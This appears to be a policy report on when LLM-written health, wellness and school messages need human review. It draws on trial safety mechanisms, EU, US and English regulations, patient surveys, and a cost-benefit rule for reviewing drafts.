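A trigger sends a message to a human reviewer when the message meets a condition. The condition may apply to a draft or, as in StayWell, to what a participant writes. The StayWell team programmed alerts in English and Spanish for words including "kill", "die", "suicide", "bridge", "hurt" and "gun". When a reply contained one of these words, the system emailed the researchers, and someone read the exchange within 24 hours.

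The system produced 20 alerts during the trial, and 19 were false. It searched for strings of letters, even inside longer words, so "skills" triggered an alert because it contains "kill", and "San Diego" because it contains "die". The remaining alert was serious. An automated text had suggested that a participant repeat something that had improved their mood before, and the participant replied, "or maybe I could just die and put myself out of my misery". The lead researcher wrote to ask whether they were safe. The participant said yes and received crisis line numbers.

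Nineteen false alarms were a small burden in a trial of this size, and arguably worth it to find one person. The greater weakness of keywords is that they miss some worrying messages. Neither "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" nor "skipped lunch to stay on track" contains any of the words listed above. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report how many alerts were false but not how many worrying replies the keywords missed, which they could have learned only by reading the replies that set off no alert.

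Checks also need to be fast, because a day is a long time for someone who is thinking about suicide. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an alert. Staff reviewed every case within two hours and found that no one needed to be contacted. A system can also respond immediately without staff. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes one that bypasses ChatGPT when a user mentions suicide or self-harm and sends prewritten text with crisis line numbers.

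If an alert system raises no alerts, there may have been no harmful content, or the system may have missed it. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a chatbot for students was supposed to alert therapists if it produced harmful content, and no alerts occurred. Testing the software on a few planted harmful examples would help to show whether it could recognise them.

Software can flag drafts for human review for reasons other than dangerous words. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes such triggers for LLM-written instructions on taking medicine. Software scores each draft for readability and for how well its meaning and facts match the source. A person must review the draft before release if a score falls below a threshold, if the dose contradicts the prescription, or if a required warning is missing. The last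 condition addresses omissions, which reviewers find hard to notice, but it works only when someone has listed in advance what the message must contain. Such a list is feasible for a drug with known side effects, but less so for a reply to a free-text note.

Jerry and colleagues treat the scores as signs of risk, not as measures of quality. They give no numerical thresholds and report no results with users, so it is unknown how many drafts their system would hold back or how many faulty ones it would miss. For Maya's app, a team might hold every draft that answers a note about food, injury or distress. They would then hold the reply to her remark about lunch, but not if she had written only "was really good today".

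### Reading after delivery

Staff can also read messages after they have gone out and correct mistakes. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, an LLM-based therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks and could keep using it for another four, while the others were put on a waiting list. According to The Mental Elf, trained staff checked all of Therabot's responses after they were sent and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate.

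In a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot with 210 participants, staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it had given medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each. If half the participants had access, they sent about 27,000 messages in the first four weeks, and staff made roughly one correction for every 2,100. This is reassuring, but it counts only the faults that staff noticed. Therabot had also been developed over years and had a separate model that screened messages for signs of a crisis, so the rate is a poor guide to how an ordinary app would perform.

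Reading every message after delivery takes as many hours as reading it beforehand. Recipients don't have to wait, but someone may act on bad advice before the correction arrives. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) mentions that use of Therabot rose at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night, when staff are least likely to be working. A correction may also fail to undo the harm. The app can tell a patient that a dose was wrong, but it would be hard to undo the effect of praising a patient for skipping a meal.

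In a sampled audit, staff read only a selection of the messages, which reduces their work. The audit can estimate how common a frequent fault is, but it is bad at finding rare ones. In the example above, the screen passed 9,415 drafts, 10 of which were faulty. Someone who reads 500 of these drafts at random, which takes almost three hours, has a 58% chance of finding none of the 10. The team might then conclude that the screen misses nothing.

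Auditors are more likely to find faulty messages if they choose what to read, for example every message that followed a note about food and a smaller share of the rest. They should still read some at random, because a selection based on known risks will contain only the problems that someone already expected. A more efficient way to measure what the screen misses is to plant faulty drafts and count how many get through, as with human reviewers.

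### Monitoring people and results over time

Checks on single messages can't reveal that four compliments over a month have taught Maya to value strictness. A team could screen everything the app has sent her recently, together with her replies. ASTRA already checks whole conversations, because Szoke and colleagues argue that a short exchange may lack the information needed to recognise a risk. They also warn that a long exchange can obscure it. Their transcripts ran to about 60 turns, so it is unclear how well this approach would work on a month of separate notifications.

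Simple records also help. StayWell asked participants to rate their mood from 1 to 9 each day, and its algorithm used the ratings to choose messages. An app could also use such ratings to decide when to stop sending them. For Maya, the app might stop sending generated encouragement and ask a coach to look at her record if she rates her mood at 3 or below for three days running, or if she mentions a missed meal on two occasions within two weeks. These numbers are invented, and a clinician would have to set the real ones. Under this rule, the app would still have sent the first bad message, but it would have called in a coach after a second skipped lunch.

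A team also needs a rule for when to pause the whole system. Suppose it asks 100 randomly chosen recipients each week whether the latest message made them feel worse. It expects about 5 to say yes and agrees in advance to pause if 12 or more do. If the true rate stays at 5%, the team will pause by mistake less than once in 200 weeks on average. If the app has drifted towards messages that make 20% of people feel worse, the team will pause in the first week about 99 times in 100. The team should set the limit before launch, because once step counts are rising, it will be tempted to explain away a bad week.

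Jerry and colleagues recommend that supervisors track how many drafts the software flags and how often reviewers overrule it, since a change in either may mean that the model is behaving differently. They don't specify when to stop. Supervisors should also check that the system is sending the intended messages. In the StayWell trial, a coding error kept 97 people in the algorithm group from receiving messages as intended, and the researchers had to remove them.

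Monitoring works best for people who keep answering. A user who feels ashamed may ignore the weekly question or delete the app, and the average among those who remain will improve. Fifty-four people left StayWell by texting "Stop", after about 17 days on average, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis of results. A team that wants to know whether its messages do harm should count the people who leave and ask those who are willing why they left.

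## What laws and official guidance require

Few laws deal specifically with personalised encouragement. A message like Maya's falls under broader rules for AI, health care and education, which ban certain techniques, require human oversight, make senders disclose their use of AI, or require approval of a product before sale. As of October 2026, an Illinois law on therapy is the only one of the main rules described here that requires a person to approve certain AI-written text before use. California gives clinics an incentive to review messages, and the other rules let whoever runs the system decide whether to review them.

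### Bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some uses of AI outright, including harmful manipulation. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, breaks this ban into conditions. A practice is illegal only if it meets all four:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
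3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Two of the bad messages to Maya would probably be legal. "Only three hours left to save your week" is deceptive and might get her to walk when she would otherwise have rested, but a 20-minute walk is not significant harm. The praise for skipping lunch could contribute to serious harm if she has an eating disorder, but a regulator would struggle to show that one compliment was a manipulative technique, or that it materially distorted what she did next.

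The case would be stronger against an app that had learned, over months, to send such praise to users who showed signs of an eating disorder. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely. A child is protected on grounds of age, and an eating disorder might count as a disability, but being tired or lonely does not qualify by itself.

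Under Recital 29 of the Act, the ban on manipulation should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards, for example on explicit consent. Ordinary, lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation either. According to ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines*, the European Commission's guidance permits systems that influence behaviour when health is the primary goal. That summary is too broad, because the recital protects treatment that meets legal and medical standards, and a health goal alone does not make a deceptive message lawful.

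The ban on manipulation took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. There is no decided case yet on how much harm from a health app would count as significant.

England's standards for schools have no such threshold. The UK government's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, is guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges. Products should not use "manipulative or persuasive strategies". The examples include:

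- flattery
- misleading the user or showing unjustified confidence
- guilt or fear as motivation
- pressure to conform, such as "Your peers have already completed this task"
- threats of punishment or lost benefits
- inappropriate promises of reward

This list includes flattery, which is not among the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues looked for. It also includes comparisons with classmates, even true ones. Small, transparent rewards such as a completion badge are acceptable, provided the software doesn't link them to a pupil's worth, status or grades. Under the standards, software also should not use techniques to prolong use, such as changing how it responds when a pupil tries to leave.

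Taken literally, a ban on persuasive strategies would stop software from giving a pupil good reasons to revise. The examples suggest the government meant something narrower, but suppliers have to work out for themselves which strategies are banned.

### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main rule on human oversight, covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

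None of this requires someone to read every output in advance. The Act does require human checks on individual outputs from systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators therefore considered such checks and did not impose them on high-risk systems generally. A team could plausibly satisfy Article 14 with an automated screen, audits and a working way to pause the system, if the people in charge were competent and had the authority to pause it.

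Most motivational messages in education probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway. Annex III of the Act lists four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

A reminder that a pupil has missed two assignments does none of these things. But software that marks a pupil's quizzes, decides that he should repeat fractions and writes to tell him so is probably high-risk, however gently it phrases the message, because it evaluates learning and uses the result to steer it. Some systems on the list are exempt from the classification if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, as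 many personalised systems do. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products, including medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could include state schools and public hospitals, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

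The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies whatever the AI system's risk class. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A company that employs reviewers must therefore take some steps to train them, but the law doesn't set a standard they must reach.

Illinois goes further on therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate directly with clients as part of therapy. AI may generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Companies also can't offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. A chatbot that acts as a therapist on its own is therefore illegal there, even if it is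 fluent and well tested, but a practice can still use AI for appointment reminders. Self-help material that does not claim to be therapy is exempt, which probably covers an ordinary walking app.

Under the English standards, software for learners should detect signs of distress in what pupils write, direct them to human help and, where appropriate, alert the school's safeguarding lead. If a pupil types that no one will help him, a member of staff may be told even if the software's reply is harmless. The standards also call for friction or a teacher's approval before pupils switch from coaching to tools that more readily give full solutions, but they have no similar requirement before software sends encouragement.

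The World Health Organization (WHO) issued advisory guidance in 2024 on large multi-modal models, a category that includes many current LLMs. The WHO warns about automation bias. It also recommends that independent auditors assess models after release if organisations use them on a large scale, and publish the results broken down by characteristics such as age, race or disability. These audits could reveal that a model gives one group worse advice.

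### Disclosure

According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one directly. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a way that other software can detect. Companies whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

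Maya types a note and gets a response, so her app probably counts as interacting with her. It is less clear whether a notification she can't answer would count on its own. If the duty applies, the app can show a notice about its use of AI the first time she opens it. A hidden mark in the text would help software identify the text's origin, but Maya wouldn't see it.

Article 50 has a separate rule for text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control. A private message to Maya isn't a publication of this kind, so her app can't use this exception by having a person review the message. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* points out that Article 50 requires transparency and does not restrict what people use AI for.

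California law gives health care providers an incentive to review private AI-written messages to patients. *California AB 3030* (California Legislature, 2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information. Their messages must include a notice that AI generated them and clear instructions for contacting a person. Both can be omitted if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) listed this exemption among the amendments made while the bill was before the legislature.

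The California law applies to each message (Morgan Lewis, *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers*, 2024), so one notice at sign-up is not enough. Messages about scheduling and billing are exempt. Facilities that break the law risk fines and action against their licences, according to the National Law Review, and physicians risk disciplinary action.

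The exemption depends on who reviewed the message and whether they read it. The physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed two-thirds of the planted errors, yet their review would apparently have qualified. A patient who received one of those faulty replies would not have been told that an AI drafted it. Maya's health coach might catch more errors, but the coach's review would qualify only if the coach held a health care licence or certificate.

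Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots covers software that uses generative AI to hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist. The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is an AI before the user first gets access, if the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The law also restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information. It gives suppliers a reason to have experts check the chatbot, though not each reply, because they can obtain a legal defence by keeping a detailed safety policy that includes testing the product regularly and involving licensed therapists in its development.

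Utah's law would not have covered the original Tessa, because its replies were prewritten. It might have covered the upgraded version, depending on how its operators described it and what users would reasonably have expected.

### Product approval

Regulators can also limit a product's functions before people start using it. With some exceptions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a medical device.

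The FDA's *General Wellness* (January 2026), which is non-binding guidance, describes which product claims fall within the agency's general wellness policy. A company can claim that its product improves fitness or helps people lose weight or manage stress. It can also mention some chronic conditions in cautious terms. For example, it can say that software that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but claiming that the software treats an anxiety disorder takes it outside the policy.

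One of the FDA's examples, which is close to Maya's situation, is software that records what people eat for weight management and alerts them, a relative or a health care provider to unhealthy eating. The FDA does not consider this a device function. To decide whether a wellness product is low-risk, the FDA considers, for example, whether it pierces the skin, is implanted or uses a hazardous technology such as a laser, but not whether its text could encourage an eating disorder. However, the FDA states that including a product under the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective.

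The guidance is stricter about text in wearable products that estimate measures such as blood pressure. Such a product loses its wellness status if it recommends or requires specific clinical action, or gives treatment guidance. It may suggest that seeing a professional could help, provided it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The wording of an LLM's messages can therefore affect whether the FDA regulates the product. For example, if an LLM freely explains the readings from a wellness wristband, one sentence about changing a patient's tablets could contradict the company's claim that the product is only for wellness.

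Products that treat mental illness go through a different process. In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not yet authorised any such device. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA and would not cover an app that only encourages people to walk.

### Three messages under the rules

The table shows how these rules apply to pre-delivery review in three cases, assuming that Maya's company offers the app directly to users in the EU and the US, the clinic is in California, and the school is in England.

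| Message | Main rules | Pre-delivery review |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's walking prompt | EU ban on harmful manipulation and duty to disclose AI; FDA wellness policy | Not mentioned |
| A clinic's medication reminder | AB 3030; FDA rules on medical software | Rewarded by AB 3030 |
| A school's attendance message | English product safety standards | Not mentioned |

The company behind Maya's walking app can send the message about lunch without anyone reading it first. In the EU, encouraging walks is not on the high-risk list, and the app would be a medical device only if the company intended it for a medical purpose. In the US, the app fits the FDA's wellness policy. AB 3030 does not apply because a company that sells a walking app directly to users is not a clinic, health facility or physician's office.

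If a California clinic ran the same app for its patients, an AI-written message about Maya's health would need the notice and contact details, unless a licensed provider had reviewed it. The Illinois and Utah laws could also become relevant if the app moved from walking prompts to therapeutic conversations about her mood or eating.

Suppose the clinic has an LLM write this medication reminder: "Evening, Sam! Time for your blood pressure tablet. You've kept this up for six days." The message names a treatment and reports whether Sam has been taking it, so it probably counts as clinical information, which AB 3030 defines as information about a patient's health status. A reminder of the date of his next appointment would not. If the message does count, the clinic must either add the notice and instructions for reaching a person, or have a qualified provider read the message. The law does not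 cover a fixed reminder that staff wrote.

Under this law, reviewing messages only spares the clinic from adding the same two-sentence notice to each one, which it could do automatically. If the clinic sends 500 reminders a day and a nurse spends 20 seconds on each, review takes nearly three hours a day. Some clinics may still prefer review because a long notice looks odd above a one-line reminder, or because they want to catch mistakes.

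The FDA's policy on device software has generally left simple prompts to follow an existing medication schedule unregulated in practice. But if the LLM added, "You missed yesterday's tablet, so take two tonight," that would be treatment advice, and the FDA could regard software designed to give it as a medical device. In the EU, software intended to guide treatment can also be a medical device, and many such devices that use AI will be high-risk from August 2028. Even then, Article 14 of the AI Act would require effective oversight of the system, not a nurse's approval of each reminder.

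**The school's attendance message.** Suppose the software writes to a 14-year-old: "Everyone else in your form was in on Monday. Mr Shaw was really upset that you weren't." This conflicts with the English standards because it uses both guilt and pressure to conform. It would be fine to write: "You missed Monday. Here's the work, and you can see Mr Shaw at lunch if you're stuck." The school doesn't have to check which message the software wrote before sending it. The standards place most of the responsibility on the supplier, who should test the product with realistic users and test each new version before release.

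A message to the pupil's parent is harder to classify. The standards list communication with parents as an administrative use. The section on manipulation covers products for teachers as well as learners, so it should apply, but several of its examples refer to "the user", here the teacher rather than the parent. The sections on detecting distress cover only products for learners, so they do not clearly require the software to detect distress when a parent replies that the child is too anxious to leave the house.

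Parents in England can be fined for a child's unauthorised absence, and they need to know this in advance. Yet under the standards, suppliers should not threaten users with punishment for failing to do something. A sensible reading would allow a school to state the rule plainly but stop an LLM from using it to frighten people, though the standards do not spell out that distinction. A school that wants to mention fines would be safer writing that part itself.

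In an EU country, the same attendance reminder would probably not be high-risk, because it does not decide admission, evaluate learning, set a pupil's level of education or monitor a test. The EU also bans AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, so the ban appears to cover software that infers a pupil's emotions from his face or voice, but not an LLM that infers them from a typed excuse.

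## When human review should come before delivery

Most senders are legally free to decide whether a person reads a message before it goes out. A nurse or teacher would catch some mistakes, but reading every message would waste a lot of effort on harmless ones. Review is most valuable when a faulty message could do serious harm and the reviewer knows enough about the recipient to notice the fault.

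### Arguments for review

A patient who gets a message in the evening telling her to double her dose may do so within minutes, so a correction the next morning will come too late. Liu and Liu propose that oversight of health LLMs should increase with how severe and urgent the problem is, how hard the harm is to reverse, how readily the user can act on the advice, and how many people the system reaches. Advice about doses is serious, hard to undo and easy to act on, while a prompt to go for a walk usually matters only because so many people receive it.

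This is a strong reason to check risky messages before delivery, but a person doesn't have to do the checking, because a message bank and an automated screen also work beforehand. Human reviewers stop only the faults they notice, and in a test by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed two-thirds of the faults.

Recipients often can't check the advice they get. Liu and Liu call this the verification gap, and consider it especially dangerous for the roughly 80 million Americans with limited health literacy. A clinician with the patient's record can check much of what the patient can't. However, people who have to wait for a reviewed answer may get an unreviewed one elsewhere. *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a January 2026 poll of 1,007 US adults in which 51% said they had used AI to make an important decision about their health care without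 consulting a professional. This weakens the case for holding back answers to people's questions until someone has reviewed them. It does little to justify sending unprompted messages without review, because people may never have sought what those messages say. Maya, for example, is unlikely to have looked for praise for skipping lunch.

Review also gives the recipient someone to hold responsible for the message. Liu and Liu point out that without a reviewer, it is hard to say whether the developer, the company running the service or the health care institution is responsible for bad advice.

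Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that human oversight can make accountability worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that these policies shift blame from the people who choose and build a system to the front-line staff who operate it. In one of his examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

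A health coach could easily end up in the officers' position. She would be the one who approved the message about lunch, but the company would have written the model's instructions and given her 11 seconds to review each draft. Having a reviewer makes the sender more accountable only if she has the time and authority to refuse a draft, and if a named manager is responsible for the whole system.

### Arguments against review

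Human review can delay a message until it no longer serves its purpose. Maya's app sends its prompt at five o'clock to get her walking in the next half hour. If a coach doesn't approve the draft until seven, Maya may be cooking, and the step count in the message will be out of date. Clinics have the same problem on a longer timescale. TechTarget reported that replies at Columbia became slower overall once clinicians had AI drafts to review.

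Most messages are less time-sensitive than a just-in-time prompt. A homework reminder, for example, is almost as useful if it's sent later, once a teacher has had time to review it. When a prompt can't wait, the app can send one that a person has already approved, which will be less personalised but arrive on time.

Cost is a more serious objection, because an organisation that has to pay someone to read every message may offer the service to fewer people. Those who lose out could be the people who find health care hardest to use. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026) had 131 patients try an LLM assistant that explained their test results directly to them. About 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. On a five-point scale, participants without a degree rated their likelihood about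 half a point higher than graduates did.

Only about 23 of the participants lacked a degree, and all of them had volunteered to try an AI assistant, so this is weak evidence at best. Wanting to use the assistant again also doesn't show that its answers were correct. Apart from some initial checks, the researchers didn't log its answers or systematically review them for errors. The supplier has since started testing newer versions on thousands of simulated conversations. A second model grades the answers, and people occasionally audit the grades.

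Cheap access can also mean worse service. Liu and Liu warn of a "digital inverse care law", under which people with the greatest health needs get the least capable tools. If a company offered reviewed messages only to paying customers, the people least able to spot mistakes might also be the least protected from them. The cost argument is therefore strongest for messages whose mistakes would do little harm.

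Review also reduces privacy. Some participants in the walking study confided in the app because no person would judge them. If Maya knows that a coach reads her notes, she may leave out the skipped lunch, and neither the model nor the coach can respond to it. An app can limit the intrusion by showing coaches only flagged notes, without names, but it has to tell users that someone may read them. For a sensitive subject such as drug use, the loss of privacy could outweigh the benefit of reviewing ordinary encouragement.

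The most damaging objection to human review is that approval becomes routine and gives false assurance. Green found that 20 of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, which an agency can satisfy by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. Another seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without setting a standard for it. In most of the research Green reviews, people follow bad algorithmic advice and overrule good advice, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Requiring oversight can then make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt.

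Green's evidence comes mainly from risk scores, facial recognition and similar predictions, and it predates LLM-written messages. Errors can be easier to spot in a message than in a risk score, because a coach can read that a message praises someone for not eating, while a judge can't tell from the score itself that it is wrong. The tutors who reviewed LearnLM's drafts changed about a quarter of them, often for good reasons, so they were not just rubber-stamping. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His conclusion that people can't be relied on to catch mistakes fits the experiment by Biro and colleagues, but reviewing messages can still do some good.

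Green also opposes letting algorithms run unsupervised. He proposes that a government agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the task, with evidence that the people overseeing it can do so effectively, and then get public approval. A state school could follow almost the same process by putting its plan to governors and parents. A private company has no equivalent public body, but before launch it could measure how often its reviewers catch problems and publish the result.

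### What patients want

Patients generally want a clinician to review AI-written messages, though less so for routine matters. Columbia University's nursing school asked 1,185 US adults to choose between speed and human involvement. The table combines results from TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* with waiting times from Folha de Pernambuco's *Maioria dos pacientes não segue orientações de saúde feitas por IA* (October 2026).

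| Kind of message | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logistical, such as booking an appointment or renewing a prescription | A faster AI reply, or waiting for a person | 57.4% preferred the AI reply |
| General, such as an administrative question | A faster AI reply, or waiting for a person | 50.6% preferred the AI reply |
| Medical, such as a question about a new symptom | A faster AI reply, or up to 48 hours' wait for a clinician to review and edit it | 63.1% preferred to wait |
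| Mental health support | A therapist after three months | 63.9% would probably use it |
| Mental health support | A chatbot monitored by a therapist, within a month | 50.2% would probably use it |
| Mental health support | AI alone, at once | 44.3% would probably use it |

The Brazilian article's full title, which translates as "Most patients do not follow health guidance made by AI without a doctor's review", overstates the findings. The survey measured preferences, not behaviour, and more than a third of people apparently preferred a quick medical answer that no clinician had reviewed. People who had experienced discrimination in medical settings were more open to such answers. The mental health results are harder to interpret because the options differ in both supervision and waiting time. Adding a therapist to the chatbot raised acceptance by only six points, but it also added a wait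 of up to a month.

Almost all of the 40 patients interviewed at an academic medical centre insisted that a clinician should review AI drafts before they go out, according to TechTarget. Most thought of the portal as a place to get things done and did not mind if a reply about a prescription sounded clerical. They expected more care in a message about a worrying test result, and some wanted the clinician to write it personally or tell them face to face. Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus-group study, similarly welcomed routine reminders but were less comfortable with AI interpreting results or recommending treatment without a clinician's input. They also doubted that an algorithm could account for differences in people's diets and lifestyles.

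Some researchers who build these systems make a similar distinction. Sarah Preum told Connecticut Public that LLMs could help with scheduling and prescription refills, even though the models in her study were too quick to diagnose and treat.

Patients may care as much about whether a doctor can overrule an AI as about whether someone reads its output in advance. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports on a survey of 5,330 US adults. Only 11% were comfortable with AI making decisions about their medication with no doctor involved. The share was 49% if a doctor could override the AI, slightly more than the 45% who were comfortable with a doctor deciding with some help from AI. In a study covered by Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, people were 18.4% more likely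 to choose an AI-assisted visit if a clinician was present, but official approval and better performance also increased their trust.

People seem to want human review for assurance that someone responsible has looked at the message, not because they dislike AI-written text. In a Duke University survey of 1,455 respondents, described in HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025), people were slightly more satisfied with AI-written replies than with human ones, but slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. Review may give less assurance than patients expect, since those who ask for it probably imagine a more careful reading than a tired physician can manage late in the evening.

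These studies mostly concern replies and clinical decisions, not unprompted encouragement. A prompt to walk is closest to a routine reminder, which patients accept from AI. Maya's note about lunch makes the reply more like a clinical message, even though she didn't ask a medical question.

The patients' answers can't simply be applied to schools, where the school chooses the system, parents may have to agree to it and the pupil receives the messages. Green mentions one relevant protest, in the UK in 2020, when crowds chanted against "the algorithm" that had been used to set exam grades. Pupils can evidently object strongly when software makes a decision that affects their future. A homework reminder doesn't involve such a decision, so they may not mind it, but a warning that they are likely to fail is closer to a grade. A school should ask its pupils, parents and teachers separately, because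 a parent might want to see every message while a 16-year-old might prefer that nobody else saw them.

Recipients may also care who the reviewer is. Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, held workshops with 10 users of a mental health service and 16 peer specialists, who have had similar difficulties and now support others. Participants thought that generic LLM text often lacked the local and personal knowledge this support depends on. In such a service, a peer specialist might be a better reviewer than a clinician who has never met the recipient.

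### When review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help decide which messages justify review. It uses five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a draft is harmful
- *c*, the catch rate
- *H*, the harm avoided when a reviewer stops a harmful draft
- *R*, the cost of reviewing one draft
- *D*, the loss caused by delaying one message

Without review, the average harm per message is *p* × *H*. With review, it falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H*, but each message also costs *R* + *D*. Review is therefore worth its cost when:

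*p* × *c* × *H* > *R* + *D*

To compare the two sides, a team has to express harm, staff time and delay in the same unit, which in the table is pounds. The figures are illustrative, except for the catch rate, which is roughly what Biro and colleagues measured in physicians.

| | Ordinary step reminder | Reply to a note about a missed meal | Message changing a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful draft (*p*) | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
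| Catch rate (*c*) | One third | One third | One third |
| Harm avoided (*H*) | £20 | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Benefit of review (*p* × *c* × *H*) | £0.007 | £16.67 | £66.67 |
| Cost of review (*R*) | £0.10 (20 seconds) | £0.30 (1 minute) | £3 (5 minutes) |
| Loss from delay (*D*) | £0.05 | £0.05 | £2 |
| Is review worth it? | No | Yes | Yes |

For the ordinary reminder, review would cost 15p and prevent less than a penny's worth of harm. It would break even only if a harmful reminder did £450 of damage on average. Review would be worthwhile in the other two cases, and those results are just as robust. For the message about a dose, it would be worthwhile even if the clinician caught only one harmful draft in 40.

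But this doesn't make it wise to send an LLM-written message about a dose. If review catches one third of the harmful drafts, the other two-thirds still go out, and the average harm is still £133 per message. The rule only compares review with no review, and the clinic may have a better option, such as a template or a phone call. Green makes a similar point about a Wisconsin court that let judges consult risk scores when sentencing, provided they kept their own discretion. The court had little evidence that a judge's oversight would make the scores good enough to use if they weren't good enough without it.

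The value of *p* also depends on what other checks the team uses. In the earlier screening example, about 15% of the flagged drafts were faulty, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. If each fault does £20 of harm, reviewing a flagged draft prevents about £1.03 of harm, and reviewing an unflagged one prevents less than a penny. If each review costs 15p, a coach should read only the flagged reminders.

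This choice is unavoidable at scale. If an app sends 100,000 messages a day, reading each for 20 seconds would take about 556 hours, or about 80 people reading for seven hours. At £0.10 per draft, this would cost £10,000 a day. If the figures for ordinary reminders applied, 100 of those drafts would be harmful and the readers would stop about 33, at a cost of about £300 per harmful draft stopped.

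Twenty seconds may also be too low an estimate. TechTarget cites research in which AI drafts saved clinicians 7% of their time per message, or about 20 seconds, which implies that handling a message took nearly five minutes. If every prompt took that long, the total would be almost 8,000 hours a day.

An output of 100,000 messages a day is large but realistic. NYU Langone Health's *Digital Health Tools Are Reshaping Healthcare in the United States* (2026) counts about 3.25 billion portal messages from US health care providers to patients between 2020 and 2025, or about 1.5 million a day, in one company's record system alone. If one in 15 of the patients who get such a message each day were also sent an encouraging message, that would add 100,000 messages a day.

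### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies to each message separately. Maya learned to value strictness from four compliments, but none of them would have had a high *p*, so none would have been reviewed before delivery. To account for cumulative harm, a team has to apply the rule to all the messages a person receives over a longer period. For example, it could ask whether a coach should spend five minutes a month reading everything the app has sent to one person.

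An average *H* can also conceal unequal harm. The £20 for a bad step reminder could mean that everyone who gets one suffers about £20 of harm, or that 99 people in 100 suffer £2 and one person, perhaps someone with an eating disorder, suffers about £1,800. The rule gives the same answer in both cases, although most people would consider the second much worse. A team should estimate *p* and *H* separately for groups it has reason to worry about. This is difficult because the people most at risk may not have told the app about their illness.

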